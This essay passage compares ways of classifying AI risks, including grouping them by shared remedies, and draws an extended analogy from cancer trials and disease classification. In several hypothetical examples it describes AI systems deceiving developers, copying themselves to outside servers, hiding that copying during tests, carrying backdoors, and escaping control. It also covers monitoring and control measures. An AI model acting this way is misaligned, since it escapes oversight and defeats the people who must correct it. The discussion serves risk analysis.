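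Clarke and Whittlestone find that the structural perspective highlights two groups of cases. In one, structural causes make an AI system more dangerous. For example, researchers publish a language model to build their reputations, and other people misuse it to produce misinformation. Or competing companies hand more and more control to AI systems because companies that hold back lose business. Clarke and Whittlestone count this second example as neither accident nor misuse, since it requires no malice or incompetence.

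In the other group, AI raises a risk that need not involve an AI system when the harm happens. This group includes the nuclear case and the possibility that AI speeds up biotechnology in general and someone uses the results to do damage. That possibility complicates B, because the attacker doesn't use AI but might depend on a laboratory technique that AI researchers' tools helped to develop years earlier. Whether AI "plays a part" in B depends on how far back the analyst traces the causal chain.

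*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes competition as a pressure that often works through other mechanisms rather than starting a separate chain of events. It also cautions that competition doesn't always make AI less safe, because customers may prefer reliable systems and companies may fear liability. Analysts therefore need to show how competition affects safety in the case they are studying.

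If competition causes harm through other mechanisms, a list that puts "structural risk" beside misuse and misalignment will count some dangers twice. For example, a developer that skips tests under competitive pressure and releases a deceptive model would appear under both misalignment and structural risk. The structural category is still useful for cases such as the gradual transfer of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm or making an obvious mistake. Other cases are clearer when classified by the final failure, with a note on how much competition contributed to it.

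"Accident" has a different weakness because it covers several degrees of responsibility. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argued that the Uber engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe, so the crash was not simply an accident. Clarke agreed. Another comment gives a finer scale, taken from law: intended harm, harm as a known side effect, a known chance of harm, a chance of harm that the person should have known about, and harm that the person could not have been expected to foresee. The engineers' decision looks most like a known chance of harm, which lawyers call recklessness. The scale separates degrees of knowledge well, but it does little to explain why a whole industry takes such chances.

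The everyday meanings of "accident" and "structural" also cause problems, because the words imply different things about blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper that defines misuse and misalignment, says that calling a product failure an "accident" seems to assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

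### Sorting by who is accountable

*TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, bases its taxonomy on accountability. It classifies society-scale harms from AI according to whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Critch and Russell arrange these questions in a tree, as safety engineers do to cover every way a machine can fail. If the answers at each branch cover all the possibilities, every case falls into a category.

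They point out that a taxonomy can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. A useful taxonomy must also reveal new risks or suggest helpful measures. Their own tree reveals a type of risk that an earlier scheme by Roman Yampolskiy tended to miss. That scheme classified harm by whether it arose intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment, which assumed that the system's creators had a single intention. When many companies' systems interact, there may be no such intention.

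Critch and Russell call this type "diffusion of responsibility". Their real-world example is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage.

In one fictional story, an algorithm predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom can't find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The new arrests lead it to predict higher risks of arrest, which makes it even harder for the people it flags to find work. Employers and the police both contribute to the cycle, but neither controls all of it.

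In another story, companies automate their management and then most other jobs, because competitors that automate more slowly fail. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other until they can mine, build, transport and manufacture without human workers or customers. They can then grow without serving people, and they gradually use up farmland, water and other resources that people need to live. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and people depend on them too heavily to shut them down.

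The other five types concern technology with identifiable creators. Its effects may be larger or worse than the creators expected, or the creators may knowingly accept harm for profit or influence. In the last two types, criminals or states use AI as a weapon. These distinctions help to identify who has to act. Police can pursue a criminal gang, but a state usually has to be restrained through diplomacy or deterrence. A harm that nobody in particular controls needs a regulator who can see how the systems of many companies interact.

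The taxonomy doesn't separate risks by how they do damage. A and D can both fall under weapons in criminal hands, although responding to A requires doctors and responding to D requires network engineers. If a government carried out the attack in D with the same software, the attack would count as a different type, but the power company would need the same defences. "Diffusion of responsibility" also covers both a crash that lasts minutes and a loss of control that takes years. A rule that halts trading could stop the crash, but halting the automated companies for an hour would do very little to prevent the loss of control.

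*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates the ways groups of AI systems can fail from seven "risk factors", or mechanisms, that lead to those failures. These include unequal information, selection pressure, and difficulty in making credible commitments. Unequal information can prevent systems with the same goal from coordinating, and can also lead systems with competing goals into conflict. Several factors can contribute to the same conflict, which might begin with unequal information, escalate because each side reacts to the other, and continue because neither side can trust a promise to stop. Because the factors overlap, they work better as a checklist for tracing the causes of an incident than as categories for classifying it.

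### Defects inside the AI system

A different approach classifies AI risks by defects inside the system, whatever harm they cause. One version has five classes of defect. A system may have learned its goals incorrectly, exceed the limits on its authority, misunderstand how the world works, misjudge its own abilities, or behave inconsistently across situations. Greater capability can make the consequences of a defect much worse, but it isn't itself a defect in this scheme.

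Grouping by causal mechanism can separate cases that the label "misalignment" puts together. Suppose two AI systems deceive their developers and copy themselves to outside servers. One has learned the wrong goal and copies itself to achieve it. The other has a reasonable goal but doesn't recognise that it lacks permission to leave. The first system's developer needs to correct its goal, while the second system's developer needs to teach it where its authority ends. A single system can have both defects, in which case fixing only one may not be enough.

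This classification explains little about the other example risks. B involves no AI system. In A and D, the model may understand the request, know its own abilities and behave consistently while it helps the attacker. Classing its failure to refuse as a defect in its limits would put a pathogen and a power cut in the same category. By design, the approach treats misuse and weak governance as amplifiers of defects, so it can't replace a scheme that covers attackers and institutions.

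The defects are also hard to observe. Developers can rarely read a system's goal from its weights, and a wrong goal can produce the same behaviour as a missing limit. A developer could retrain both systems on examples of when to ask permission and then test them in new situations. If only one stopped copying itself, that would be some evidence that their defects differed, although the one that stopped might have learned to hide its copying during tests.

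## Does a shared mechanism mean a shared remedy? Evidence from medicine

To test whether diseases with a shared mechanism respond to the same remedy, cancer researchers have given one drug to patients whose tumours share a mutation but grow in different organs. The results only partly support the idea.

### How doctors came to define diseases by cause

In the early nineteenth century, doctors usually defined a disease by its symptoms. Different causes can produce the same symptoms, so each disease had a long and varied list of possible causes. *Universal etiology, multifactorial diseases and the constitutive model of disease classification* (Fuller, 2017) describes how this changed once researchers showed that particular germs cause particular diseases.

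Doctors used to recognise tuberculosis by its symptoms and by lumps in the lungs, which several infections can produce. In 1882 Robert Koch presented evidence that one bacterium caused the disease, and he later redefined tuberculosis as the illness caused by that bacterium. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck observed in 1977 that once doctors knew a disease's cause, they came to treat that cause as essential to the disease. The philosopher Alex Broadbent calls this approach the "monocausal model", because it requires every case of a disease to have the same specific cause.

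Doctors had a practical reason to classify diseases by cause. Codell Carter, whom Fuller quotes, says the change rested on the belief that people can best control and understand diseases through their causes. Paul Ehrlich, who heard Koch's 1882 lecture, later led the laboratory that made the first effective antibiotic against a specific disease, syphilis. But new treatments often took decades to arrive.

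A cause that every case of a disease shares isn't always a useful basis for a category. Broadbent points out that patients need oxygen to stay alive, so oxygen is necessary for every disease. A germ is a better basis because doctors can attack it without killing the patient.

Even so, germs and remedies don't match one to one. Smart (2014), in *On the classification of diseases*, notes that one type of human papillomavirus can contribute to both growths in the throat and genital warts, which few people would call the same disease. Many antibiotics also work against many different bacteria. A doctor can often choose the right drug knowing only that an infection is bacterial, so the category that matters for treatment is much broader than the individual germ.

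Stroke, heart attack and many other common diseases have no single necessary cause. Smoking makes a stroke more likely, but people who have never smoked have strokes too. Fuller argues that doctors define these diseases by what is happening in the body, whatever caused it.

### Why treatment response might follow from the mechanism

In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (2026), de Canson applies Boyd's theory of natural kinds to disease, arguing that if individual diseases are natural kinds, then a mechanism holds each one together. "Mechanism" here means the process that keeps the disease going, not the event that started it.

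De Canson's main example is multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells destroy myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres. When this happens in the optic nerve, the patient loses vision. The damage shows up on brain scans and tends to build up, which worsens the disability. Drugs that dampen the immune system help many patients because immune activity drives the disease. The mechanism therefore explains the symptoms, test results, prognosis and response to treatment, and why they occur together.

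The match between mechanism and treatment is imperfect even here. De Canson acknowledges that patients with the same form of multiple sclerosis can respond differently to the same drug, for reasons nobody yet understands. In the relapsing-remitting form, other immune cells repair some of the myelin and symptoms ease for a time, while in the primary-progressive form this repair does not happen. Doctors classify these forms as one disease or two depending on their purpose, and de Canson sees no need for a stricter answer. But no purpose would justify grouping multiple sclerosis and heart disease as a single disease, because there is no mechanism that those two, and only those two, share.

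### One mutation in many organs

Doctors have traditionally classified cancers by the organ where they begin, and now also classify some by mutation. One such mutation, BRAF V600, affects a protein in a chain of signals that tells cells to divide, leaving the signal permanently on. *The evolution of BRAF-targeted therapies in melanoma* describes a trial in which vemurafenib, a drug that blocks the mutant protein, shrank tumours in 53% of 132 patients with melanoma, a skin cancer.

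About half of melanomas have a BRAF V600 mutation, but it also occurs in many other cancers, usually in a small share of patients. *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations* (Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues, 2015) reports a "basket" trial of vemurafenib in these other cancers. A basket trial brings together patients who have different cancers but the same mutation. All 122 patients, from 23 centres, received vemurafenib, and 27 of the 37 with colorectal cancer also received a second drug, cetuximab. For most of the cancers, a response meant that the measured tumours shrank by at least 30% in total diameter.

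| Cancer | Treatment | Patients assessed | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | Vemurafenib | 19 | 8 (42%) |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis, two related rare diseases | Vemurafenib | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | Vemurafenib | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Bile-duct cancer | Vemurafenib | 8 | 1 (12%) |
| Colorectal cancer | Vemurafenib | 10 | 0 |
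| Colorectal cancer | Vemurafenib and cetuximab | 26 | 1 (4%) |

The lung result shows that a shared mutation can identify a useful treatment that doctors would not normally consider. The skin cancer drug worked in a similar share of lung cancer patients. Hyman and colleagues compare the 42% response rate with 7% for a standard second-choice chemotherapy. The comparison is rough because the trial had no control group and the 7% comes from patients whom doctors had not selected by mutation. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* gives a response rate of about 37% among 62 patients, so the lung result held up fairly well when researchers treated more people.

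The drug clearly failed against colorectal cancer, with no responses in ten patients. If these tumours responded as often as the lung tumours, the chance of that result would be 0.58^10, or about 0.4%. *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC* also lists three other small studies of BRAF drugs used alone against colorectal cancer, which together found two responses in 48 patients.

The trial included too few patients with the rarer cancers to show how those cancers compare. One of the eight patients with bile-duct cancer responded, which is compatible with a true response rate anywhere from under 1% to 53%, so the drug might work as well against bile-duct cancer as against lung cancer, or hardly at all. Hyman and colleagues conclude that classifying cancers by mutation cannot entirely replace classifying them by organ.

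### Why the drug fails in one organ

Laboratory work suggests that when a drug blocks BRAF, a protein that carries a growth signal, colorectal cancer cells activate EGFR, a surface receptor that also promotes growth. The tumour therefore keeps growing even though the drug has blocked its target. Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues (2026), in *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours*, suggest that some lung, thyroid and brain tumours depend more closely on the BRAF signal, so blocking it does them more damage.

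If EGFR helps the tumour survive when BRAF is blocked, blocking both should work better than blocking BRAF alone. Hyman and colleagues changed their trial to test this by adding cetuximab, which blocks EGFR. Only one of 26 patients responded, although about half the patients had some tumour shrinkage. Twelve of the 27 patients given both drugs had already taken a drug against EGFR, which may have made their tumours harder to treat.

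Later trials gave the idea more support. Cetuximab combined with encorafenib, a different BRAF drug, produced responses in 19.5% of 220 patients with colorectal cancer, according to *BRAFV600E-mutant metastatic NSCLC*. In another trial that Lefkovits and colleagues review, doctors also gave a drug against MEK, the protein that BRAF activates next, and 47% of patients responded. Both figures are well above the results for BRAF drugs alone, although comparing response rates between trials is risky because the patients may differ in how ill they are and which drugs they have already taken.

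For lung cancer, doctors instead pair a BRAF drug with one against MEK, and don't need to block EGFR as well. One such pair worked in 68% of patients in a trial in the same review, while BRAF drugs alone produced responses in 33% to 45%. Patients with either cancer can therefore benefit from a BRAF drug, but what else they need depends partly on the organ.

Patients with cancer in the same organ can also respond differently to the same drugs. In one trial that combined a BRAF drug with a MEK drug, 69% of slow-growing brain tumours responded, compared with 33% of fast-growing ones. In a lung cancer trial of another such pair, the response rate was 75% among previously untreated patients and 46% among previously treated ones. Lefkovits and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of 3,141 patients with BRAF-mutant cancers other than melanoma. They concluded that these drugs work against many cancers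 but that their effect varies with the type of tumour and its biological context. Only three of the studies were randomised, and fewer than 10% of the patients had cancers outside the lung, brain, thyroid and digestive tract. There is therefore least evidence for people with rare cancers. Few trials study their disease, so they might gain most from a drug that works regardless of organ.

A defender of grouping by mechanism could reply that the lung and colorectal cancers never shared a mechanism, because only the colorectal one includes the EGFR response. By the rule that Craver examines, doctors should then split the category. But doctors have to identify the mechanism before they treat, when they may know about the mutation but not about the cell's other signals. And if every difference in response proves that the mechanisms were different, "same mechanism, same remedy" becomes true by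 definition and can't help anyone choose a drug for the next patient. A shared mechanism is good evidence that a remedy will carry over from one disease to another, but the system around that mechanism can still stop the remedy from working.

### Approving drugs regardless of organ

Regulators have accepted classification by mechanism for some drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, for patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier treatment and could not repair certain errors in its DNA, regardless of the organ affected. The agency then conditionally approved larotrectinib for tumours in which an NTRK gene has fused with another gene. The fusion produces a faulty TRK protein that drives growth, and the drug blocks it. Lefkovits and colleagues report that entrectinib and then five more drugs have also received approvals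 that apply across organs.

One of these approvals covers the BRAF drug dabrafenib and the MEK drug trametinib for advanced cancers with the most common BRAF V600 mutation. Such approvals let patients with rare cancers get a drug without waiting for a trial in their cancer, which might never happen. But the results for BRAF drugs show that a drug approved this way doesn't necessarily work equally well in every cancer.

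### When doctors match drugs to mutations as a general policy

The French SHIVA trial tested whether patients would do better if doctors chose drugs by matching them to a tumour's molecular defects, whatever organ it came from. *Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy* reports that the researchers screened 741 patients with advanced cancer for whom standard treatment had failed. They looked for defects in three signalling pathways that they could match to one of ten treatments, and found a match for 293 patients. They then randomly assigned 99 patients to a matched drug and 96 to whatever treatment their doctor chose, which was mostly chemotherapy.

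Matching made little difference. Half the patients on matched drugs had died or seen their cancer grow within 2.3 months, compared with 2.0 months in the other group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Severe side effects affected 43% of patients on matched drugs and 35% of the others, which could also be due to chance. The researchers concluded that doctors should not give these drugs outside their approved uses except in trials.

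Patients could switch to the other group's treatment when their cancer grew, and 95 did. Belin and colleagues later checked how often the new treatment controlled the cancer for more than 1.3 times as long as the old one. This happened in 37% of patients who switched to a matched drug and 61% of those who switched away from one, according to *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients*. Researchers made this comparison after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's main result, but it gives no sign that matching helped.

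SHIVA tested its own matching rules fairly, but it is weak evidence about how well the best matches work. *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine* notes that many of the matches had little biological support, and that about 80% of patients received a single drug that acts on hormones or on the PI3K growth pathway. A drug that acts on one part of a pathway won't necessarily help when the defect is in another part. The vemurafenib trial started from a much closer match, between one mutation and a drug designed to block its product, and even that failed against colon cancer.

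The two trials also differ in that Hyman and colleagues tested whether tumours would shrink, while the SHIVA researchers tested whether patients would do better than on another treatment. A drug could shrink some tumours in every organ and still be a bad choice if another treatment works better.

### Sorting illness by the care people need

Unlike doctors choosing a drug, health planners have to decide how many clinics to open and which staff to train, and a classification of diseases by cause may not help them do this. Statistics on illness and death commonly separate communicable diseases, which people can catch, from noncommunicable ones. In *Is It Time to Reassess the Categorization of Disease Burdens*, Setel, Saker and colleagues (2004) argue that this division may be of limited use to planners in low-income countries, and propose adding a second classification by the kind of care people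 need.

Diseases that are alike in being communicable can need different kinds of care. HIV is communicable, but someone living with it needs regular appointments and medicine for life, much like someone with diabetes. A planner who groups HIV with other infections could underestimate the need for long-term care. Setel and colleagues classified diseases by whether they are communicable and by the care they require, using worldwide estimates of illness for 2000 and records of deaths in Tanzania. They found that grouping diseases by care could shift planners' priorities, and called for further evaluation.

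Later researchers have used similar classifications on a larger scale. In *Characterising acute and chronic care needs* (2025), Zuniga, Zumla and colleagues sorted worldwide estimates of disease burden for 2019 by whether a condition needs short-term or long-term care. Conditions that need long-term care accounted for about 68% of the years of healthy life lost to disability or early death, and those that need short-term care for 27%. They conclude that health systems, which are often unprepared for long-term conditions, need to adapt.

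Planners can also group conditions by the more specific kind of help they need. *Global burden of emergency and operative conditions* (Wimmer, Sarabu and colleagues, 2025) counts conditions that need treatment within hours or days, and conditions that may need someone with surgical training. *The relationship between burden of childhood disease and foreign aid* groups diseases that similar technologies can address. Its vaccine-preventable group includes measles, which spreads easily from child to child, and tetanus, which children get through contaminated wounds. The two diseases have very different mechanisms, but a vaccination programme can prevent both.

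These figures measure need, and planners can't turn them directly into a budget. Long-term conditions could account for 68% of the burden but warrant a larger or smaller share of the money, depending on how much good the available treatments do. A health ministry that sorted illness only by care would also lose information about causes that it needs for prevention. For example, clean needles help to prevent HIV but not diabetes.

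## Grouping by shared remedy

Health planners group diseases by remedy when they put measles and tetanus together because vaccines prevent both. An analyst can group AI risks the same way by listing the risks and remedies, estimating how much each remedy would reduce each risk, and putting together the risks that respond to the same remedies. The estimates for one risk make up its remedy profile.

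### A worked example

The table gives profiles for the four example risks. The figures are fictional and only illustrate the method. Each is the share of the risk that a remedy would remove if nothing else changed, so 0.3 means a 30% reduction.

| | 1. Model refusals and access limits | 2. Screening of DNA orders | 3. Monitoring of model behaviour and use | 4. Hardening of critical software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
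| A. Pathogen made with AI help | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B. Pathogen made without AI | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C. AI system that deceives its developer | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D. AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A model's refusals can't stop B, because the attacker never asks a model for help. They don't stop C either, because the deceptive system acts without a harmful request to refuse. Hardening, which means finding and fixing weaknesses in important software, helps against C because a system trying to escape control may have to break into other computers.

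Cosine similarity is one way to compare two profiles. The analyst multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two profiles' lengths. A profile's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ + x₄y₄) / (|x| × |y|)

If no entry is negative, the result lies between 0 (no remedies in common) and 1 (the same remedies in the same proportions). A and B share only DNA screening, so their products add up to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The length of A is √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.54, and the length of B is 0.4. Their similarity is therefore 0.16 / (0.54 × 0.4) ≈ 0.74.

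C and D score 0.72, A and D score 0.45, and A and C score 0.31. B scores 0 with both C and D. The two highest scores give the groups {A, B} and {C, D}. The first group combines a risk that involves AI with one that doesn't. The second combines misuse by a human hacker with misalignment in a deceptive AI system. Comparing how the damage spreads gave the same two groups, but the two methods may not always agree, because DNA screening acts long before anything spreads.

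Cosine similarity does not measure how well the remedies work. If DNA screening reduced some other risk by only 4% and no other remedy reduced it, that risk would still have a similarity of 1 with B. The groups show which remedies matter for which risks, but setting a budget also requires the sizes of the reductions and the costs.

The result also depends on whose remedies go on the list. A government can use all four, but an AI developer mainly controls remedies 1 and 3. On that shorter list, A and D have identical profiles and score 1 with each other. C scores 0.55 with each of them, and B has no profile. A developer would therefore group A with D, keep C separate and leave B out.

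### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose definitions of misuse, misalignment and structural risk appeared earlier, aim to sort routes to harm into broad groups that similar remedies can address. They rely on features they expect to make the remedies differ, rather than on estimated profiles. The main feature is which actor, if any, has bad intent.

| Area | What drives the harm | Main remedies |
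|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is an adversary | Training the model to refuse, vetting users, monitoring, protecting the weights |
| Misalignment | The AI system is an adversary | Better supervision and training, then monitoring and limits on what the system can reach |
| Mistakes | The world is complex | More capable systems, keeping AI out of extreme-stakes decisions, automatic checks on its actions, release in stages |
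| Structural risks | Incentives, culture and similar forces | Often a separate remedy for each risk, including new norms and institutions |

In this scheme, a mistake is harm that the developer didn't intend and the AI system didn't know its output would cause. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The power cut could look the same as one caused by the hacker in D. But a hacker searches for gaps in the defences and changes tactics when one attack fails, while an agent making a mistake does neither. Ordinary testing and safety engineering therefore work much better against mistakes than against hackers.

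Shah and colleagues think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, except in military uses and in research in which people might create a dangerous technology without realizing it. They therefore leave mistakes out of their detailed plan. They also leave out structural risks, because an AI developer has little power to create the norms and institutions needed to address them.

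Shah and colleagues also state that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They would start with the remedies from both areas and look for further ones that suit the combination. Such overlap would make incidents harder to count, but it does little harm to someone choosing remedies, who can use both lists.

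The company has kept the four areas in other accounts, with small changes of wording. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which introduces the plan to the public, calls the third area "accidents". In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan also lists four categories and admits finding the systemic ones "really hard".

The essay *Alignment is not all you need* supports the division by giving each kind of risk its own response. According to the essay, malfunctions should largely disappear as systems become more competent. Existing measures, such as those that already stop bioterrorists, and better protection of infrastructure could address most misuse. The essay says researchers have worked on misalignment for years without being sure how to solve it.

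### The case against separating misuse from misalignment

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that draws on research done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that once AI systems are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful, and what follows looks much the same as if the system had chosen the goal itself. Ngo doubts that risks should be divided by who chose the goal.

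The technical part of the argument pairs misalignment problems with similar misuse problems. Developers use much of the same equipment to monitor AI systems for misalignment and users for misuse. A misaligned system might behave well until some situation makes it switch to a different goal, and a person might plant a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. In both cases, researchers have to find inputs that radically change the model's behaviour. Similarly, one AI system might send another a hidden message that leads it to do harm, much as a person might write a "jailbreak", a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards.

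Ngo's second argument is that the same risk, even under the single heading of misuse, can call for opposite governance policies. People usually discuss bioweapons as something terrorists might make with an openly released model, which is a reason to restrict such models. But Ngo points out that military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. A state would have powerful AI whether or not anyone released it openly, and open models might help everyone else prepare a defence. Misalignment varies too, since a misaligned system on one isolated server is a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

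Ngo proposes replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and companies that break the law. Ngo thinks people working on safety usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge. The coalition's size matters more, because spreading AI widely creates a risk from small coalitions, while concentrating it creates a risk from large ones.

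Others have made parts of this case. Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, found the usual labels unhelpful for specific scenarios. In one that Grace considers likely, AI gives a group of people what they want by using up distant or future resources that the group neither owns nor cares about. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay on how a small group could seize power with AI, finds that many remedies for such a coup also work against a takeover by AI itself. These remedies include checking models for secret loyalties, monitoring AI systems for suspicious activity, and stopping insiders from tampering with training.

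### Which remedies the two risks share

The dispute is partly about facts, and DeepMind's lists of measures help settle it. The two lists overlap a good deal, though Shah and colleagues did not write them to answer Ngo.

| Measure | Use against misuse | Use against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects people who seek dangerous help | Detects harmful actions by the model |
| Access limits | Restrict who may use the model | Restrict what the model can reach |
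| Attack by a test team | Testers act as hostile users | Testers make the model itself hostile |
| Security | Keeps thieves away from the weights | Treats the model as an untrusted insider |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Main use | Little direct use |
| Amplified oversight | Little direct use | Main use |

Amplified oversight means using AI systems to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers while a person decides which answer is right. Misuse is rarely this hard to judge. A person can usually recognise a request for help with a pathogen as harmful, but might not notice a subtle flaw in a long program written by a system more capable than any programmer.

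The first four measures carry over with a change of target. The grouping depends heavily on whether each counts as one remedy or two. On the developer's short list, C scored 0.55 with A and D because all three respond to monitoring. If monitoring users and monitoring the model were separate remedies, with the same figures as before, C would share no remedy with A or D and would score 0. The right score is somewhere in between, because a team can use the same logs, filters and reviewers for both jobs but needs different examples of what to look for.

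Some remedies for misalignment may increase misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. If users want to harm people, a system that reliably follows their wishes is more dangerous than one they can't control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although alignment doesn't have to do so in principle. Their argument concerns future systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, and they expect a milder version of the trade-off in today's systems.

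The matrix can represent this with negative figures. Suppose a fifth remedy, training that makes a model follow its operators' intentions more closely, reduces C by 0.4 but increases A and D by 0.1 each. The similarity of C and D then drops from 0.72 to 0.34, and D becomes more similar to A, at 0.47, than to C. C and D were grouped together only because the original list left out the kind of training that reduces C most.

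Ngo is therefore right about the outer defences, such as monitoring, security and limits on access, which a company would waste effort building twice. DeepMind has the better argument about training, where the two risks need different work and their remedies may conflict.

Ngo's criticism of "misuse" holds up well on governance. A model's refusals can stop an ordinary customer, but they won't restrain a chief executive or a government with the authority to remove those refusals. Useful remedies against people in charge include transparency about what a company's models can do and rules that stop any one person from using an unrestricted model alone. If risks are grouped by remedy, misuse by outsiders and misuse by those in control should therefore be separate groups.

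The term "misaligned coalition" doesn't by itself group risks by shared remedy, because it covers both a terrorist cell and a military government. Ngo concedes that the proposal doesn't clearly classify coalitions except by size. Whether people or AIs are in charge also matters more than Ngo allows, at least after the coalition is discovered, because the police can't arrest an AI system.

### Filling in the matrix with real estimates

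Nobody has published a matrix like the invented one with a measured reduction in every cell. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a survey of 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, grouped as one risk.

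| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of the model | 51–84% |

These percentages count experts and don't measure reductions in risk, so a measure that 80% of experts agree works might still remove only a small part of the danger. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Real companies and regulators will often do worse. Only a quarter of the people invited took part, and 7.9% of those who did worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence of how hard the measures are to carry out in practice.

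Lists of remedies don't help much with the missing figures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 remedies from 13 prominent documents. Seven of the documents explicitly link their remedies to risks, two do so implicitly, and four don't. The researchers tried sorting the remedies by the risk they address, but found that more of them fitted a structure based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a remedy acts on technology or people. They call matching remedies to risks a critical next step. They did not assess how well the remedies work, what they cost or how they affect one another.

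Even the column headings can be unclear. The same researchers found that documents use "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for work done by different people with different methods. Two experts who both score red teaming at 0.3 may have different remedies in mind.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of several remedies at once in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, so that participants could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They estimated that with a package of "pragmatic mitigations" in place, only five risks would stay above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental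 harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

A risk can stay above the line because the package does little for it or because it started out high, so those five risks don't necessarily form a group that resists remedies. The experts had put dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, so even a halving would have left that risk just above the line. The experts judged the package as a whole, so their answers can't show which remedy worked on which risk, which is the information that makes up a remedy profile.

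*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities that would help an attacker. It fell to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and screening became mandatory for orders of DNA and similar material.

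That is a reduction of about 73%, which suggests that remedies 1 and 2 are worth having. But this figure combines the two remedies, and it also combines A and B, since the question covered human-caused epidemics with or without AI. To fill in the matrix, researchers would have to ask about each remedy and each kind of attacker separately.

The forecasts also show how quickly such estimates can go wrong. One of the hypothetical future abilities was matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent didn't expect this before 2030, but the researchers found that models had already done it. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a randomised trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. Forecasters with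 strong track records did better than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates converged.

Better experiments can therefore improve the figures, but few experts understand both AI development and a field such as biology, according to participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They also noted that formal methods for collecting these experts' judgments are expensive. Some wanted to test language models as a substitute, while others worried about the lack of evidence that this works.

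Small errors in the figures can change the groups. In the invented matrix, screening reduces A by 0.4. If the true figure were below about 0.24 and the other figures stayed the same, A would be more similar to D than to B. An analyst should repeat the calculation with a range of plausible figures and trust only the groups that appear throughout that range.

### Missing, changing and general remedies

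A risk that no known remedy reduces has the profile (0, 0, 0, 0). Its length is zero, so calculating its cosine similarity would mean dividing by zero. The analyst has to drop the risk or put it in a leftover group with all the other such risks, which may have nothing else in common.

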